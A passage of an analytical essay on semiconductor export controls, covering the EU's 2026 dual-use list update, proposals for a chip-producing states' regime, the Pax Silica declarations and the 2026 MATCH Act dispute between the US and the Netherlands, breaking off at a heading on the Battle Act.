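In the EU's control list, an entry's number often shows where the control came from. A zero after the letter usually indicates a Wassenaar control, as in 3B001, while a five indicates one from outside the regimes. The 2026 update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and for cleaning single wafers under 3B501, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB. The update also expanded the list of controlled chips under 3A501. The five in both numbers indicates that Wassenaar had not agreed to these controls, although the same EU document included decisions it took in 2025.

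The new route is not especially fast. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) records that officials from the member states had a draft of the 2026 list in January and a revised version in April. The Commission announced the final version on 14 September, and it took effect on 20 November. The decisions that Wassenaar's members made in December 2025 thus took more than eleven months to enter EU law, compared with three months in 2001. Russia, which can block decisions in Vienna, has no part in this later delay.

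Britain has similarly acted under its own law. In November 2025 it moved its national controls on emerging technologies into a "500 series" and added chipmaking equipment, partly to align with changes the EU had made the week before, according to Global Sanctions' *UK amends export control regulations* (2025).

Britain changed its controls again in 2026. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) separated changes that the regimes had agreed in 2025 from new controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. It attributed the new controls to Britain's "wider international commitments". Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and the changes were due to take effect on 1 December, according to an updated notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

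### Wassenaar minus one

Officials and analysts use the term "Wassenaar minus one" for the general approach in which governments work outside the arrangement to adopt controls that all or nearly all members except Russia support. American and EU officials discussed the idea in January 2024, and CSIS used the term for several possibilities, including a new organisation without Russia. So far governments have mostly left Wassenaar in place and added controls of their own.

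This preserves much of the common technical list, which has been Wassenaar's most useful product. The EU's 26 Wassenaar members now share one list. Counting them and the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and Norway, at least 32 of the arrangement's 42 members have adopted additional controls, though the controls differ. These members include all six countries that supplied most chipmaking equipment in the early 2000s. Members can still use Wassenaar's meetings to work out technical definitions, then adopt the text themselves if Russia objects. VDMA, which represents German and other European machinery makers, urged governments to do this.

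Wassenaar's reporting rules do not automatically extend to the new entries. If Canada refuses to license a quantum computer that only the additional lists cover, Wassenaar does not require it to notify Japan, and a Japanese firm may take the order without either government knowing that they disagreed. This is less likely within the EU, because EU law requires a member state to consult another that has recently refused an essentially identical export. The wider group has no comparable public rule, and no secretariat to keep an authoritative text, record refusals or point out when national lists begin to diverge.

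The loss is smaller than it would be if Wassenaar's notices had worked well. The additional lists do not change licensing, so a government that lists a new machine can still approve its sale to anyone. Wassenaar minus one addresses Russia's power to block changes to the list, but it does not stop the remaining governments from undercutting one another, which is what the old disputes over chipmaking equipment and machine tools were mostly about.

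The arrangement's wider influence may also weaken. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but maintain similar controls, and the secretariat holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Its head, György Molnár, called the lists a global standard and a "public good" in a speech to the Arms Trade Treaty conference (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). Countries that copy Wassenaar's list will not adopt controls that only the EU, the UK or Japan has introduced unless someone persuades them separately. Japan's trade ministry proposed in April 2024 to work more closely on export controls with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines.

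Some members might choose to stay away. CSIS warned that trying to exclude Russia could alienate other members and leave a "minus several" arrangement. It also found that European governments were wary of controls that openly targeted China because they feared damaging their trade and investment there. Supporters of new controls disagreed about how to proceed. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime, while the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU worried that small companies would struggle to follow conflicting national rules.

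Some governments may also doubt that they can lawfully list an item without a regime's decision. The best-documented case is the EU. In May 2024 the Council was still considering whether the Commission needed a new legal power to add items temporarily, and the Commission acted only after all the member states had declared their commitments. France, Spain, Italy, Japan and the others that adopted national controls evidently thought they had the authority. Those that did not may have lacked the power, or may have had no industry to regulate or no wish to restrict it. CSIS named no government that had declined for legal reasons, but it warned that many countries' laws rely on Wassenaar's lists. Dissolving the arrangement to escape Russia's veto could therefore weaken controls that already work.

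## Since 2022: Proposals for a regime among chip-producing states

Each government still decides alone what to license, even under the controls adopted outside Wassenaar. Several American analysts want to go further and found a plurilateral regime, an arrangement among a few selected states, smaller than the existing multilateral regimes. They agree that it should include the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment but disagree about its purpose. Most say little about how it would settle a dispute over a sale.

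### Four proposals

Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein published their proposal in May 2022, less than three months after allied governments restricted exports to Russia. Wolf had been the US Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export administration from 2010 to 2017, and Weinstein was a researcher at Georgetown University. They called for a successor to CoCom, which Lind and Mastanduno, who oppose the idea, call "CoCom's daughter". For years American officials had asked allies to control items that were not on the regimes' lists, and the allies had replied that their laws gave them little power to do so. But in 2022 the same allies changed their rules within weeks. Wolf and Weinstein wanted to build on this cooperation before it faded.

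They would have kept the four existing regimes and given the new one the tasks those regimes could not perform. One task was ordinary non-proliferation work that Russia might obstruct, and the others went well beyond non-proliferation. Members would resist China's efforts to dominate important technologies, make their own supply chains more secure, and keep commercial technology from governments that would use it for repression. Members would also respond to Chinese and Russian policies of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces. Because many of the goods involved are too common for a control list, members would also restrict sales to particular buyers and for particular uses.

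Wolf and Weinstein thought attempting all this at once would fail. They suggested that the members first write down the controls they had already imposed on Russia, then draft a charter, and then quickly agree on one new control to show that the regime worked. The most likely choice was a licence requirement for unlisted goods going to military users in countries under an arms embargo, which several allies already had in some form. To join, a government would need the legal power to control items outside the existing regimes and to apply controls to named countries. It would also have to spend more on licensing and enforcement. In return, members would remove many export controls on trade with one another, and most American extraterritorial controls would no longer apply to their exports.

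CSIS made its case a few months later, after the American controls of October 2022, and concentrated on chips. It was worried about American toolmakers. Applied Materials had cut its sales forecast for one quarter by about $400 million, and shares in Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had each fallen by more than 18 per cent. Peter Wennink, then the head of ASML, had said that Chinese customers could already find alternatives to some American machines in Japan, Europe and Singapore. CSIS feared that without common rules, foreign companies would replace American parts in their products and take American firms' customers.

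CSIS proposed a coalition that would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which do not belong to Wassenaar. Members would agree on a precise list of technologies, coordinate their checks on shipments and buyers, and notify one another of exports in advance. The United States had failed to get a rule requiring advance notice when it negotiated Wassenaar.

The strictest proposal came from André Brunel, an American technology lawyer, in a February 2024 article in C4ISRNET. He wanted a binding treaty among the United States, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. It would name China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as targets and let each member veto another's exports of advanced semiconductor technology. Brunel argued that Washington could not keep persuading export-driven economies to give up sales to China, and that American companies should support a treaty that bound their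 rivals too. The same group could later coordinate chip subsidies and restrictions on investment in China.

Brunel acknowledged that winning the necessary two-thirds vote in the US Senate would be hard. The other five governments might be harder to persuade, because they would be giving Washington a legal right to stop their companies' sales. CoCom's members had accepted only a political obligation, and had sometimes ignored it.

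In July 2026 Chen and Tozzi's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, published in Just Security, proposed a less formal body with the same six members. It would start with chipmaking equipment and later extend to the rest of the chip supply chain. Chen and Tozzi wanted to hold back China's production of advanced chips and also of "foundational" ones, the older kinds used in cars and refrigerators. They expected China to overtake Taiwan as the largest producer of foundational chips by 2027.

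Chen and Tozzi saw the STRIDE Act, a bill in Congress, as the foundation for this body. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in late April 2026, but it had not become law when they wrote. It would require the secretary of state to work out shared objectives with allies and coordinate with them on aligning export controls. The talks would cover equipment, design software, skilled workers and materials, including the light-sensitive chemicals and special gases that chip factories use. The duty would fall only on the American government, and no ally would have to agree to anything, so Chen and Tozzi overstated the bill's effect when they wrote that it would "effectively establish" a coordinating mechanism. They also supported a companion bill, the MATCH Act, which would pressure allies that did not follow American controls.

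### Members, targets and lost sales

| | Wolf and Weinstein (2022) | CSIS (2022) | Brunel (2024) | Chen and Tozzi (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | A core group of "techno-democracies", not named | Allied suppliers, with Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | United States, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | The same six as Brunel |
| Items | Listed items, plus unlisted goods for certain buyers and uses | A defined list of advanced technologies, chiefly for high-end chips | Advanced semiconductor technology | Chipmaking equipment first, then the whole chip supply chain |
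| Target | Mainly China and Russia, but not only them | China's high-end chip industry | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, by name | China |
| Voting rule | None given | None given | Each member can veto another's exports | None given |
| Licence coordination | Common licensing policies | Advance notice of exports | The veto | Common licensing policies |
| Enforcement | Better-funded national agencies working together | Coordinated customs and end-user checks | A binding treaty | Equivalent national standards, with American pressure on governments that refuse |
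| Compensation for lost sales | Easier trade among members and relief from most American extraterritorial controls | None, beyond equal rules for competitors | None, though members might coordinate subsidies | Better trade terms with the United States |

A regime for chips needs Taiwan because of TSMC, but none of the other five governments in Brunel's group has diplomatic relations with Taiwan. If the regime were based on a treaty, they would have to decide whether signing it with Taiwan amounted to recognition. An informal body like CoCom could more easily avoid the question.

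The United States has already made a separate agreement with Taiwan. According to Just Security, Article 5.2 of their Agreement on Reciprocal Trade requires Taiwan to bring the American foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. In exchange, Taiwan gets better access to the American market. Chen and Tozzi suggest offering similar terms to other allies.

Naming China would also cause trouble, since Japan and European governments have avoided doing so in their own controls. Wolf and Weinstein's proposed first step, a control on military buyers in countries under an arms embargo, would cover China without naming it. Members would still have to decide how strictly to treat licence applications for sales to Chinese buyers.

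None of the proposals would compensate companies for lost sales. Their main argument is that a company can accept a restriction if its competitors face the same one. A shared restriction addresses undercutting, but companies would not lose equal amounts. A rule that took away much of ASML's Chinese business would have little effect on a toolmaker with few Chinese customers. Chen and Tozzi add that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer have to compete with Chinese buyers for ASML's machines. This would help ASML only if those chipmakers bought more machines.

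Only Brunel describes how members would settle a disagreement over a sale. Common licensing policies would prevent some disputes, but governments can apply the same policy to the same buyer and reach different conclusions.

### One lithography machine under three rules

Suppose Brunel's six governments have formed a regime, and a Chinese chipmaker orders an older immersion lithography machine from ASML, saying it will make chips for cars. The Dutch government is inclined to believe this, but the American government suspects that the factory will use the machine to make near-frontier chips, as other Chinese firms have done. Suppose also that a Japanese company makes a comparable machine and no American company does. Machines like this have been contentious in practice. The Netherlands did not require its own licence for ASML's older immersion models until September 2024, a year after it restricted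 the more advanced ones.

With a transaction veto, the United States could block the sale. The Dutch might offer conditions in return for approval, such as regular inspections of the factory. They might also defy the veto, because the decision would affect many later orders.

The United States would also have to submit its own exports to the other five members for approval. In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling China its H20 chip, which was designed to comply with earlier American controls. If Brunel's treaty had been in force and covered that chip, the Netherlands could have vetoed those sales. An American president might be as reluctant as the Dutch government to accept such a veto.

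A majority rule would work differently, and its effect would depend on how the members wrote it. A majority is four of the six votes, so if a sale needs majority approval, the Dutch must find three other governments to support them. If a sale can proceed unless a majority objects, the Americans must find three others to oppose it.

If only Japan sides with the United States, the sale goes ahead under either version, and Washington has less room to keep pressing the Dutch because the group has endorsed their decision. If Taiwan also objects, the vote is three to three, and the sale fails if it needs a majority in favor but goes ahead if only a majority against it can block it.

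The Dutch would have their own objection to majority voting. South Korea and Taiwan have large chipmakers that compete with Chinese ones, so they could benefit from voting to block the sale of a machine to a Chinese factory, while the Dutch company ASML would lose the revenue. If outvoted, the Dutch government might well question why it should comply.

A no-undercut rule would forbid members from approving a sale that another member had already refused. If the Chinese chipmaker had first tried the Japanese company and Japan had refused a licence, the Dutch would have to refuse as well. But if it went to ASML first, there would be no earlier refusal, and the Dutch could approve the sale. The United States, the government most opposed to the sale, could not trigger the rule by refusing a licence itself, because no American company would be applying to sell such a machine.

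The rule would be more useful for machines that deposit thin layers on wafers or measure them, because American companies make these and have foreign competitors. An American refusal would then bind Japan and the Netherlands. Buyers would learn to approach the most lenient government first, so members would also need to tell one another about pending applications, as CSIS proposed. For lithography, advance notice would give the United States time to object before the machine left the factory, though the Dutch government would still make the decision.

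### Weaker shared threat, larger trade

In their 2025 case against a new CoCom, Lind and Mastanduno accept that a small group of allied countries controls the important technology, as in the Cold War, but they doubt that these countries want the same thing. The Soviet Union threatened CoCom's members directly, and the members belonged to military alliances formed against it. The United States now regards China as its main rival, and Japan has a territorial dispute with China. South Korea and Taiwan fear being caught in a war between China and the United States, and worry about provoking Beijing. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China. NATO has become more concerned about China, but largely because China supports Russia.

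The best evidence Wolf and Weinstein gave that allies could still act together was the coalition against Russia, though they admitted that few issues are as clear as one country invading another and that China would be harder. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment is stronger evidence, because it concerned China and led to new Japanese and Dutch controls. But a former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed only "under significant duress". If that is right, the understanding is weak evidence that the allies share a view of China.

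The economic comparison is even less favourable. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is, by Lind and Mastanduno's account, the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Asked about leaving the Chinese market, the chairman of South Korea's SK Hynix said, "We won't be able to recover." SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC also have factories in China, and the Biden administration gave the three companies waivers to keep supplying those factories with all but the most advanced restricted equipment. A new regime would probably need similar exceptions, which members without factories in China might resent.

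A narrow regime would directly cost Germany or Japan far less than their total trade with China, since chipmaking equipment is only a small part of what they sell there. But China can retaliate by restricting other trade. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, graphite and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It has told South Korea that companies must not sell equipment made with Chinese rare earths to American military contractors. Even the United States has given way, allowing H20 sales to resume in August 2025 and lifting restrictions on chip design software, reportedly in exchange for Chinese concessions on minerals.

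Equal rules among the six suppliers would stop a Japanese competitor from taking ASML's Chinese customers, but Chinese toolmakers would still benefit from the foreign companies' absence. Huawei is building a research centre in Shanghai to develop lithography machines, with a reported 30,000 employees and recruits from ASML and the large American toolmakers.

In April 2026 China gave itself the power to forbid foreign companies operating there from obeying certain foreign laws that apply beyond their own borders. Chen and Tozzi argue in Just Security that if the Netherlands controlled ASML's machines under Dutch law, the United States would not need its foreign direct product rule, and China would have no basis for using the new power. That might spare ASML from contradictory orders, but it would not stop China from punishing the Netherlands in some other way.

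The advocates' argument about timing is stronger. Lind and Mastanduno blame the lack of an institution for the months in which Chinese factories could stock up before the Japanese and Dutch controls began, and they point out that CoCom's decisions applied to all members at once. A standing body could negotiate privately and set one starting date. That would also protect a government that wanted to move first, since its companies would not have to give up sales while their competitors kept selling.

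The American government would have to wait for its partners, though, which it was unwilling to do in October 2022, and sales would continue in the meantime. Each member would still need to change its own law, which can take the EU almost a year even after its governments have accepted a control. A common starting date would help only if members gave their officials the power to act quickly. If news of the talks leaked, buyers would rush to place orders.

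Lind and Mastanduno also question how much suppliers could achieve even if they were united. Chinese companies have absorbed foreign technology much better than Soviet factories did, and have also learned to train AI models on weaker chips linked together. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation. Their examples show that Chinese companies can adapt, but not that they would have advanced more slowly with free access to the best equipment. In 2022 CSIS expected the complexity of the supply chain to make substitution very difficult, and the high cost and low yields of China's most advanced chips suggest that it has. A regime could plausibly delay China and raise its costs. Whether that would be worth its members' lost trade depends on how long the delay would last, which nobody can estimate well.

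### Lists that grow

The Biden administration described its controls as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict limits on a few technologies. Lind and Mastanduno think such controls tend to spread to more technologies, for three reasons they take from CoCom's history. Officials find it hard to separate civilian technology from military technology. They are also tempted to use controls to punish unrelated behaviour. And politicians gain by accusing one another of being too lenient.

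Recent American policy fits this account. In October 2023 the United States extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. In December 2024 it added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and on the high-speed memory used in AI systems. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that he had fought "every day" to keep the range of controlled technologies small, against pressure from the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies.

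As the list grows, each partner is more likely to find something on it that its companies want to sell. Japan balked when Washington tried to include chemicals, an important Japanese export. The STRIDE Act would direct American diplomats to raise those chemicals again.

Lind and Mastanduno expect a formal body to make this worse, because it would give Washington a convenient place to pursue other foreign policy aims. This is a good objection to Wolf and Weinstein's proposal. Members that agreed about lithography might quarrel over human rights or over which supply chains to protect. Wolf and Weinstein said that their regime should not become a tool of trade protection, but they did not say how members would tell a legitimate economic security control from a protectionist one.

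The objection is less convincing against a body limited to chipmaking equipment. Requiring consensus on what to list helped keep CoCom's list shorter than the American one, as the dispute over array processors showed. The same rule in a new body would protect Japan and the Netherlands from controls they opposed, provided the United States did not impose those controls through its own law.

That is a large proviso, given how often Washington has used extraterritorial controls. Chen and Tozzi also want the regime to expand from equipment to the entire chip supply chain and to restrain China's output of ordinary chips. An ally that accepted controls on military grounds might see the second aim as an attempt to suppress a commercial competitor.

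### Taking sides and Pax Silica

Lind and Mastanduno's final objection is that a formal regime would force governments to choose between the United States and China, or at least appear to. Many European governments wanted CoCom to stay secret and informal in 1949, when the threat was greater and they had less trade to lose. A country such as South Korea might now decline to join, and the United States would then face pressure to penalise an ally it had hoped to recruit. Lind and Mastanduno concede that a standing body could align its members' controls and improve enforcement, but they advise Washington not to create one.

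Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains, gives some idea of what governments will sign. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). In June 2026, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed the Netherlands, Germany and the EU among the members. Taiwan attended the launch as a guest but was not on that list. Five of the six governments in Brunel's and in Chen and Tozzi's proposals had therefore joined. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories.

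The signatories gave up little by signing. The words "export controls" do not appear in the declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full. In the closest passage, the signatories recognise the importance of "coordinating the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies from "countries or entities of concern". This covers only enforcement, and each government still sets its own policy. The signatories did not agree to control any item, refuse any buyer or tell one another about refused licences. They did say they intended to cooperate on investment security and to act against unfair trade practices by other countries.

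A version on the website of the Government of Lithuania is even weaker. It has "cooperation on" enforcement where the December text has "coordinating", and it does not mention the countries of concern. It is unclear which governments signed this version, but someone evidently wanted a text that referred less directly to China.

Europeans have described the initiative mostly in economic terms. When the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026, it spoke of secure supply chains, better coordination with trusted partners and opportunities for European business (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, called the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduced no new semiconductor policies. The initiative could still help a future export control regime indirectly,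 because China would have less leverage over the members if they found sources of minerals elsewhere.

Ten of the participants went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. It commits them to protecting sensitive technology from unauthorised access and illicit transfer, and sets out a shared definition that includes software, components and production processes. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) lists five working groups, on subjects such as supply chain security and the adoption of AI, but none on export licensing. The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. The commitment on illicit transfers could help against smuggling and theft, but if the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell a machine to China, the sale would be legal even if the United States objected.

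*UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. A regime for chipmaking equipment would also need the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan, which did not sign, though they may not have objected to the text. South Korea's signature counts slightly against Lind and Mastanduno's fear that it would stay away, but signing has not required it to refuse any sales.

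Governments have still come under pressure to take sides. In August 2026, *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a draft American letter to the 35 countries that had signed the Pax Silica declaration or a separate statement on AI. The letter warned them that they could not also join a rival Chinese framework for AI. After the San Francisco meeting, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of forming an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026). Supporters of a formal regime could argue that siding with Washington already harms these governments politically, without giving them common export controls in return. So far, however, the harm has been criticism in a newspaper, and a joint refusal to sell China chipmaking equipment would probably harm them much more.

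## 2026: The MATCH Act and the dispute over compelling allies

While analysts debated a voluntary regime, the US Congress took up a bill that would compel allies to follow American controls. Republican Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act on 2 April 2026, and senators from both parties introduced their own version on 13 April. The bill would give allies a deadline to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China. If they missed it, the Commerce Department would have to apply those restrictions to their companies. The STRIDE Act, by contrast, would only require American officials to seek coordination.

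### What the bill would restrict

The bill would keep some machines out of almost all of China, and almost everything out of some Chinese factories.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) covers chipmaking machines that China and a few other "countries of concern", including Russia and Iran, cannot yet make in volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. American agencies would draw up the list of machines, but Congress would set a minimum that includes every immersion lithography machine and several kinds of tools for etching chips and depositing materials on them. The Netherlands already requires licences to export ASML's immersion machines, but under the bill it would have to refuse nearly all of those licences for China.

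The factory restrictions apply to Chinese plants that make advanced chips and to Chinese companies that make chipmaking equipment. They cover any item the United States can bring under its export rules, which could include chemicals and spare parts as well as machines. The Senate bill singles out five Chinese companies: the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Huawei.

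The bill would also require a licence for servicing, which it defines to include repair, calibration, training, software updates and remote troubleshooting. Chinese factories still have the machines they bought before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023, and may struggle to keep them running without the manufacturers' help.

Existing foreign-owned factories in China are largely exempt, so Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could keep equipping their plants there. The machine restrictions would apply to any new plants they built in China.

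### American law on a Dutch machine

The bill's threat relies on the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over some foreign-made goods. A machine falls under the rule if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. If the rule covers a lithography machine that ASML assembles in the Netherlands and sells to a factory in Shanghai, ASML needs an American licence as well as a Dutch one, even though the machine never enters the United States. American officials can fine ASML or cut it off from the American parts and software it needs for its next machine, although they cannot stop the shipment at a Dutch port.

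The MATCH Act would extend this claim almost as far as it can go. It would let the Commerce Department control a foreign machine that has any controlled American content at all, or that contains a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Chipmakers almost everywhere use American tools or design software, so nearly any machine with electronics would be covered. The department could also act indirectly, by forbidding suppliers to provide essential American components for machines bound for China.

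### The test and the deadline

An ally would pass if its controls had "the same practical effect" as the American ones, which depends on how it decides on licences as well as whether it adds the machines to a control list. If an ally passed and later "materially weakened" its controls, the United States would have to reimpose its own within 60 days. Under the House text, lenient licensing practices count as weakening. These provisions go further to prevent undercutting than any arrangement since CoCom. The Dutch government would still issue the licences, but it would have little discretion over sales to China.

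Unlike CoCom's veto, however, the MATCH Act would give allies no say over what the United States sells.

Press reports give different deadlines because the bill has several versions. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 36 to 8 to approve a softer version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill, 13 April | House committee's text, April |
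|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after the bill becomes law | 240 days |
| Possible extension, once only | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Licences for the restricted machines | Refuse | Presume refusal, which leaves room for exceptions |
| What officials must certify before acting against an ally | That diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm American security | That the ally has not adopted the controls |
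| Expiry | None | After five years |

Baumgartner's original House bill also set 150 days, according to FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). In June he proposed adding the bill to the House's annual defence bill, again with 240 days (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026)). That draft would have had American agencies consult allies about which machines to restrict, and let the agencies keep their findings on allied compliance confidential. Some governments might find it easier to comply quietly, as CoCom's members did.

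News reports in November gave 150 days, so congressional negotiators may be working from the Senate's text. They had not published a final version by 4 December.

Either deadline would be tight. Japan took 289 days to follow the American controls of October 2022, and the Netherlands took 329. Both would have missed a 240-day deadline, though Japan would have met it with the extension. Neither would have met the Senate's deadline, even with the extension. Allies would also have more to do now, because the bill covers servicing and would have them refuse licences, not merely require them.

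### The case for a threat

Congressman Michael Baumgartner's office presented the MATCH Act as a way to close "critical gaps" in controls (*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, 2026). According to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the bill mainly targets ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and is meant to stop them from selling China equipment that American companies may not. American Compass, a conservative policy group, and two other groups urged House leaders to support the bill, arguing that China was exploiting the gaps.

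The Senate's text calls a diplomatic agreement "the best and most sustainable path", preferably one with positive incentives. It includes no incentives for allies and would only have officials assess some. It sets a deadline because an ally whose companies are still selling has little reason to hurry. The months of extra sales before the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 support this view.

Pressure has also worked on the Netherlands before. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Dutch criticised American restrictions in 2023, adopted their own that year and have tightened them several times since. Supporters of the bill can take this as a sign that the Dutch would give way again, but it also shows that Washington won substantial concessions without a statutory deadline.

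The bill's structure has a successful precedent in the 2022 US controls on Russia, which exempted countries with similar controls from the foreign direct product rule. But those governments already wanted to restrict sales to Russia and would probably have acted without the exemption.

With a public deadline, Chinese buyers would know how long they have to place orders, a drawback the sponsors acknowledge. Officials who wanted an extension would have to report what they were doing to prevent stockpiling, but the bill would not stop allied companies from selling in the meantime. Restrictions on servicing are the main safeguard, since they would make a stockpiled machine less useful.

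### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government had begun lobbying against the bill by June. On 18 November, Stanciuc (2026) quoted its foreign ministry in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* as telling POLITICO that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". Eight days later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the bill went "way too far". He said "We will not simply be told what to do" and that he would ask the American administration not to enforce the bill if Congress passed it.

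Much of the Dutch concern is about ASML, Europe's most valuable listed company, which got nearly a third of its 2025 revenue from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The actual loss would depend on which machines the American agencies listed and how much ASML kept selling to foreign-owned factories in China.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that the limits would only push Chinese competitors to develop their own machines faster. ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but the bill evidently takes account of foreign competition, since beyond its minimum list it would restrict only machines that China cannot match. Under the Senate's definition, a machine would avoid restriction on these grounds only if Chinese toolmakers could meet 75 per cent of demand in China and the other countries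 of concern, and a Chinese industry could make substantial progress before reaching that threshold.

On 30 November the Dutch took their case to a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported them, and several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. These details come from Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which draws on POLITICO's reporting. Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has reason to play up a quarrel among American allies, but the article's quotations are consistent with the Dutch minister's statements in parliament.

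After the meeting, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that the EU's existing controls were effective, with "no leakage". But the bill's sponsors mainly object to sales that European governments allow. Even with no smuggling, the EU licensing system could still permit sales of ASML machines that Washington wants to stop. Šefčovič also offered closer coordination "on an equal footing", which the bill would not provide.

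Germany also has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with essential parts. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European high-tech companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide. The House text lists optics and lasers among the components that agencies should consider restricting, so American controls could apply directly to German companies even if the Netherlands complied.

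### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan, home to Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron, would face much the same demands as the Netherlands. The factory restrictions would also reopen Japan's argument with Washington over chemicals, because they could cover chemicals for any Chinese plant making advanced chips.

South Korea's interests are more mixed. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories, which protects Samsung's and SK Hynix's large investments in China, and it would hold back CXMT and YMTC, their competitors in memory chips. But any South Korean company that makes the restricted equipment or its components would lose customers, and China could respond by restricting the minerals it sells to South Korean industry.

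Taiwan has already promised to write the foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations in exchange for better access to the American market. A Taiwanese company that broke the American rule would then also be breaking Taiwanese law, which officials in Taipei would have to enforce. The Netherlands has never given the United States that kind of help. Because Taiwan depends on American arms for its defence, its consent is a poor guide to what European governments would accept for similar terms.

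### China's answer

China's government denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It could go further by using a power it gave itself in April to forbid foreign companies in China from obeying certain extraterritorial laws.

Suppose a lithography machine breaks down at an SMIC factory after the United States has extended its controls. Dutch law permits ASML's engineers to repair it but does not require them to. American law forbids the repair without a licence, which Washington will not grant, and China orders ASML to ignore the American law. ASML must then break either American or Chinese law.

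Chen and Tozzi's solution is for the Netherlands to adopt the restrictions itself, but this would work less well for repairs than for exports. A Dutch rule that stopped engineers from working in Shanghai would also regulate conduct outside the Netherlands, and China might decide that its April rules covered the Dutch rule too.

### The route through the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and legislators often attach other measures to it because it is very likely to become law. In July senior senators put the MATCH Act into a package of changes to the Senate's defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which deal with sales and smuggling of AI chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported this on 15 July and noted that the Trump administration had not yet stated a public position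 on the three bills. American Compass described the Senate's version of the MATCH Act as stronger than the one the House committee had approved. The House passed its own defence bill later that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026).

Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that linking the MATCH Act to the defence bill had made the act much more likely to be adopted, and that his main priority was to have it removed from the bill. The next day, ten Dutch members of parliament submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions (Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026)).

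The lobbying does not seem to have worked. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export control bills, evidently the same three, to the final defence package. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last legislator whose approval was needed and that the text could appear within days. As of 4 December the MATCH Act was not yet law, because both houses still had to pass the package and send it to the President.

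### Compared with the Battle Act and the pipeline sanctions

The United States has tried to compel its allies before, through the Battle Act of 1951 and the sanctions on the Siberian gas pipeline in 1982.

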